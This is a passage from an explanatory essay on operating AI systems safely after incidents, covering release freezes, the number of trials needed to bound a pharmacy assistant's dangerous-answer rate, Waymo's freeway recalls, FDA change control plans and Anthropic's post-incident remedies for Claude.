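A strict halt can last a long time, because an outage that uses the whole budget in a day stays in the four-week total for four weeks. Google Cloud (2018) accepts that a month-long freeze may be impractical, but recommends that the team at least slow its releases drastically so that engineers have time to fix the causes. In another example policy from Google Cloud, reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is exhausted and nobody has found the root cause. The root-cause condition is sensible, since a freeze offers less protection once engineers have found and removed the cause.

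A halt cannot stop a vendor from changing a rented model. It could also harm customers by keeping a corrected leaflet from them, so the pharmacy should exempt safety corrections to its data from the halt.

### Performing well and failing safely

An operator can use what it learns from an incident to make the system perform well, or fail safely, in more conditions. If the pharmacy's assistant learns to answer dosing questions in Welsh, its operating range grows. If it only learns to recognise Welsh and pass the customer to a Welsh-speaking pharmacist, it answers no more questions than before, but fewer people receive a bad answer.

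NIST asks that systems fail safely, and suggests that operators document the conditions in which tests have shown that they do. Under security, NIST also aims to widen the range of conditions from which a system can return to normal. An assistant that stops safely but takes two days to restart would meet only the first aim.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross, and slow down without stopping. Better flood detection alone would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water and needed a safer response to it.

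Waymo had no final remedy at first, so it narrowed the cars' operating range. NHTSA describes an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps, which every affected car had by 20 April. Narrowing permitted use is right when an operator can't yet make the system perform well or fail safely in some condition. But a weather limit protects people only if the operator notices in time that conditions have crossed it. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo paused its Atlanta service in May after cars again encountered floodwater.

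### How much evidence an extension needs

Suppose the pharmacy wants the assistant to give doses in Welsh, and will accept at most one dangerous answer in 10,000. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy needs 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 trials without a dangerous answer. Pharmacists would need 500 hours to check the answers at a minute each. With one dangerous answer, the same bound would take about 47,000 trials, and with two, about 63,000. The pharmacy should fix the number of trials beforehand, because stopping whenever the results look good makes the bound too low.

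Systems with an acceptable rate of dangerous answers often fail this test. If the assistant's true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a dangerous answer. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the pharmacy wrote 300 questions and reworded each of them 100 times, it would have 30,000 trials. But if the wordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, those trials give little more information than 300 independent ones, and the bound is close to 1%.

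Showing that a system fails safely can take far fewer trials. Suppose a filter checks every dose against the confirmed list. If the model gives a dangerous answer at most once in 100 questions, and the filter misses at most one dangerous answer in 100, customers receive at most one in 10,000 questions. Establishing each bound takes 300 trials without a failure, so the pharmacy needs 600 trials instead of 30,000. The confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90%, slightly lower than before. At 50 Welsh questions a day, pharmacists could check the model's 300 answers in six days, before customers see them, while checking 30,000 would take 20 months.

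This shortcut works only if the dangerous answers planted in the filter's test resemble the model's real mistakes. The confirmed list must also be independent of the leaflets the assistant reads.

### Why old evidence expires

Even 30,000 successful trials are evidence only about the version the pharmacy tested. A new model may handle Welsh better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. The pharmacy cannot check 30,000 answers by hand for each of 40 releases a quarter, which would take 20,000 hours in total. It could instead replay the saved questions on both versions, let a program compare the doses, and have pharmacists check only the answers whose dose has changed. This preserves much of the earlier evidence, but only for the saved questions.

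Conditions can change even if the software does not, as when the British screening sites acquired newer mammography machines. If the pharmacy started selling new medicines, its old trials would not cover questions about them. An operator should therefore record which version, data and users each test covered, and decide which changes require new tests.

### Driverless cars on California's freeways

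California's regulators approve extensions of a driverless service in stages. In a letter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo attached the DMV's approval of an expanded operating range, dated 21 November 2025. Almost nine months later, on 14 August, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Earlier evidence applies less well to a new vehicle and a larger area, so a fresh review is reasonable.

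Regulators can also reduce a range, as the DMV did for freeways in November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first half of the year, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later counts.

| Dates in 2026 | Reported events in closed freeway lanes or construction zones | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
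| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, updates the software from 16 June and resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | |
| 9 November | 3 | The DMV bars Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then pauses freeway rides nationwide |

The causes varied. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo's June remedy therefore aimed both to help the cars perform well, by improving their recognition of construction zones, and to make mistakes less dangerous, by slowing cars that might already be inside one and giving remote assistants more ability to help.

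By 29 June, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the new software, but similar events were occurring again by October. This is unusually clear evidence that completing a repair does not always prevent a repeat. An operator that tracked only whether its review actions were complete would have recorded a full success.

Nobody has published how many closed freeway lanes the cars encountered, so we can't conclude from the counts of 6, 7 and 11 that the cars got worse. Waymo said in May that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 11 events in the 40 days from 1 October would be about one per 36,000 construction zone encounters. But most of those encounters were presumably on ordinary streets. If one in 100 involved a closed freeway lane, there would have been about one event per 360 closed-lane encounters.

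A summer without events would not have been very reassuring either. With no events in the 98 days before October, the upper bound on the event rate would still be 3 ÷ 98 per day, or about one event a month. The 11 events in 40 days were more frequent than that, perhaps because one badly marked closure can cause events in several cars or because roadworks changed.

After the DMV's order, Waymo stopped freeway rides in the five of its 13 operating areas that offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It then recalled 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The reported condition doesn't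 specify a failure rate or number of trials. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence with a person ready to take over.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical AI get some changes authorised in advance. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits a plan listing the changes with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure.

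According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an overview of the method, a plan describes each type of change and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce it. Typical changes include retraining on new data and adding a new kind of input. The plan also includes the criteria for passing the tests, so a manufacturer can't lower them after seeing disappointing results.

Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets as the original device for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also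 compared the new version with the old one in subgroups of patients to confirm that it was not meaningfully worse for any subgroup.

Comparing the new version with the old one is important because an update could meet the original targets and still perform worse than the version it replaces. The comparison is less informative for small subgroups. If the new version missed none of 30 patients with the disease in a subgroup, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as about 10%.

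| | Driverless cars in California | Medical devices with a change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | Each extension | The device and a set of later changes |
| Evidence for a change | A new review of that extension | Tests with criteria fixed in advance |
| What limited the recent example | Repeated entries into closed lanes | Targets for sensitivity, specificity and subgroups |
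| Main weakness | "Reliably" has no stated number | The plan covers only changes that someone foresaw |

Change control plans have a serious weakness when used for repairs after an incident, since an incident often reveals something nobody had foreseen. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses proposals to adopt such plans in EU device law, notes that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't anticipate changes when they apply. A plan might cover retraining on images from a new scanner, but an entirely new way of handing cases to a doctor might need a new application.

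A plan also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when a change is necessary. More than 1,500 AI devices had FDA clearance or authorisation by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing such devices after their release. Most stay fixed after authorisation. A gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it, and the manufacturer would have to find it through its own monitoring.

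### What Anthropic changed after its faults

Anthropic's two public reviews let readers compare announced remedies with a later decline. The first three rows of the table come from the September 2025 review and the rest from the April 2026 review.

| Remedy | Earlier fault it addressed | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive quality tests, run continuously on production systems | All three bugs, especially the routing bug | The tests cover only the paths and tasks they include |
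| Tests for unexpected characters before deployment | Corrupted outputs | They look for one symptom |
| An exact method for finding the most probable tokens | Faulty choice of tokens | Slightly less efficient |
| More staff on the exact public version of Claude Code | Repeated deletion of reasoning | A display experiment had hidden this bug from staff who tried public versions |
| Code review with access to more of the related code | Repeated deletion of reasoning | Anthropic reports a trial on only one known fault |
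| Broad tests of every prompt change on each model | Length limits | Depends on the tests including the affected tasks |
| Longer trials and gradual releases for changes that could reduce intelligence | Lower default effort, length limits | Engineers must first recognise the risk |

The exact token method is the strongest of these repairs because it removes the faulty shortcut instead of monitoring for its effects. Anthropic had used the shortcut for speed, but found during the investigation that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow.

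Engineers did not expect the change that deleted Claude's reasoning to reduce intelligence, so the last remedy might not have covered it if the rule applied only to changes with an obvious risk to intelligence. It would be safer to gradually release every change that affects what the model receives, except for urgent repairs.

Anthropic also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy, in response to the slow diagnosis in 2025. The company has not described how well the tools worked the following spring.

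The second decline does not show that the September remedies failed, because the 2026 faults were in the product around the model, and tests of the model's servers could have worked perfectly without revealing them. Anthropic immediately confirmed that its API and servers were unaffected, which may reflect better testing. It also began investigating complaints sooner than in 2025.

But in both episodes, users noticed a decline that Anthropic's tests did not initially reproduce, and the company struggled to distinguish their complaints from ordinary feedback. The first set of remedies had not fixed this weakness. Anthropic could have drawn a broader lesson from 2025 and tested the whole product as customers use it, including long and interrupted sessions. Outsiders cannot tell from two episodes whether Anthropic is learning overall, because they cannot see the faults that the new tests caught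 before release.

Anthropic could test this more directly by replaying all six faults, with variations, against its current release process. It has done so for one of them. When given the related code, its review tool found the deletion bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the faulty change, so customers could not have relied on it to prevent that incident. Finding one bug that engineers already understood is also little evidence of how many unknown bugs the tool would find or how many false alarms it would raise.
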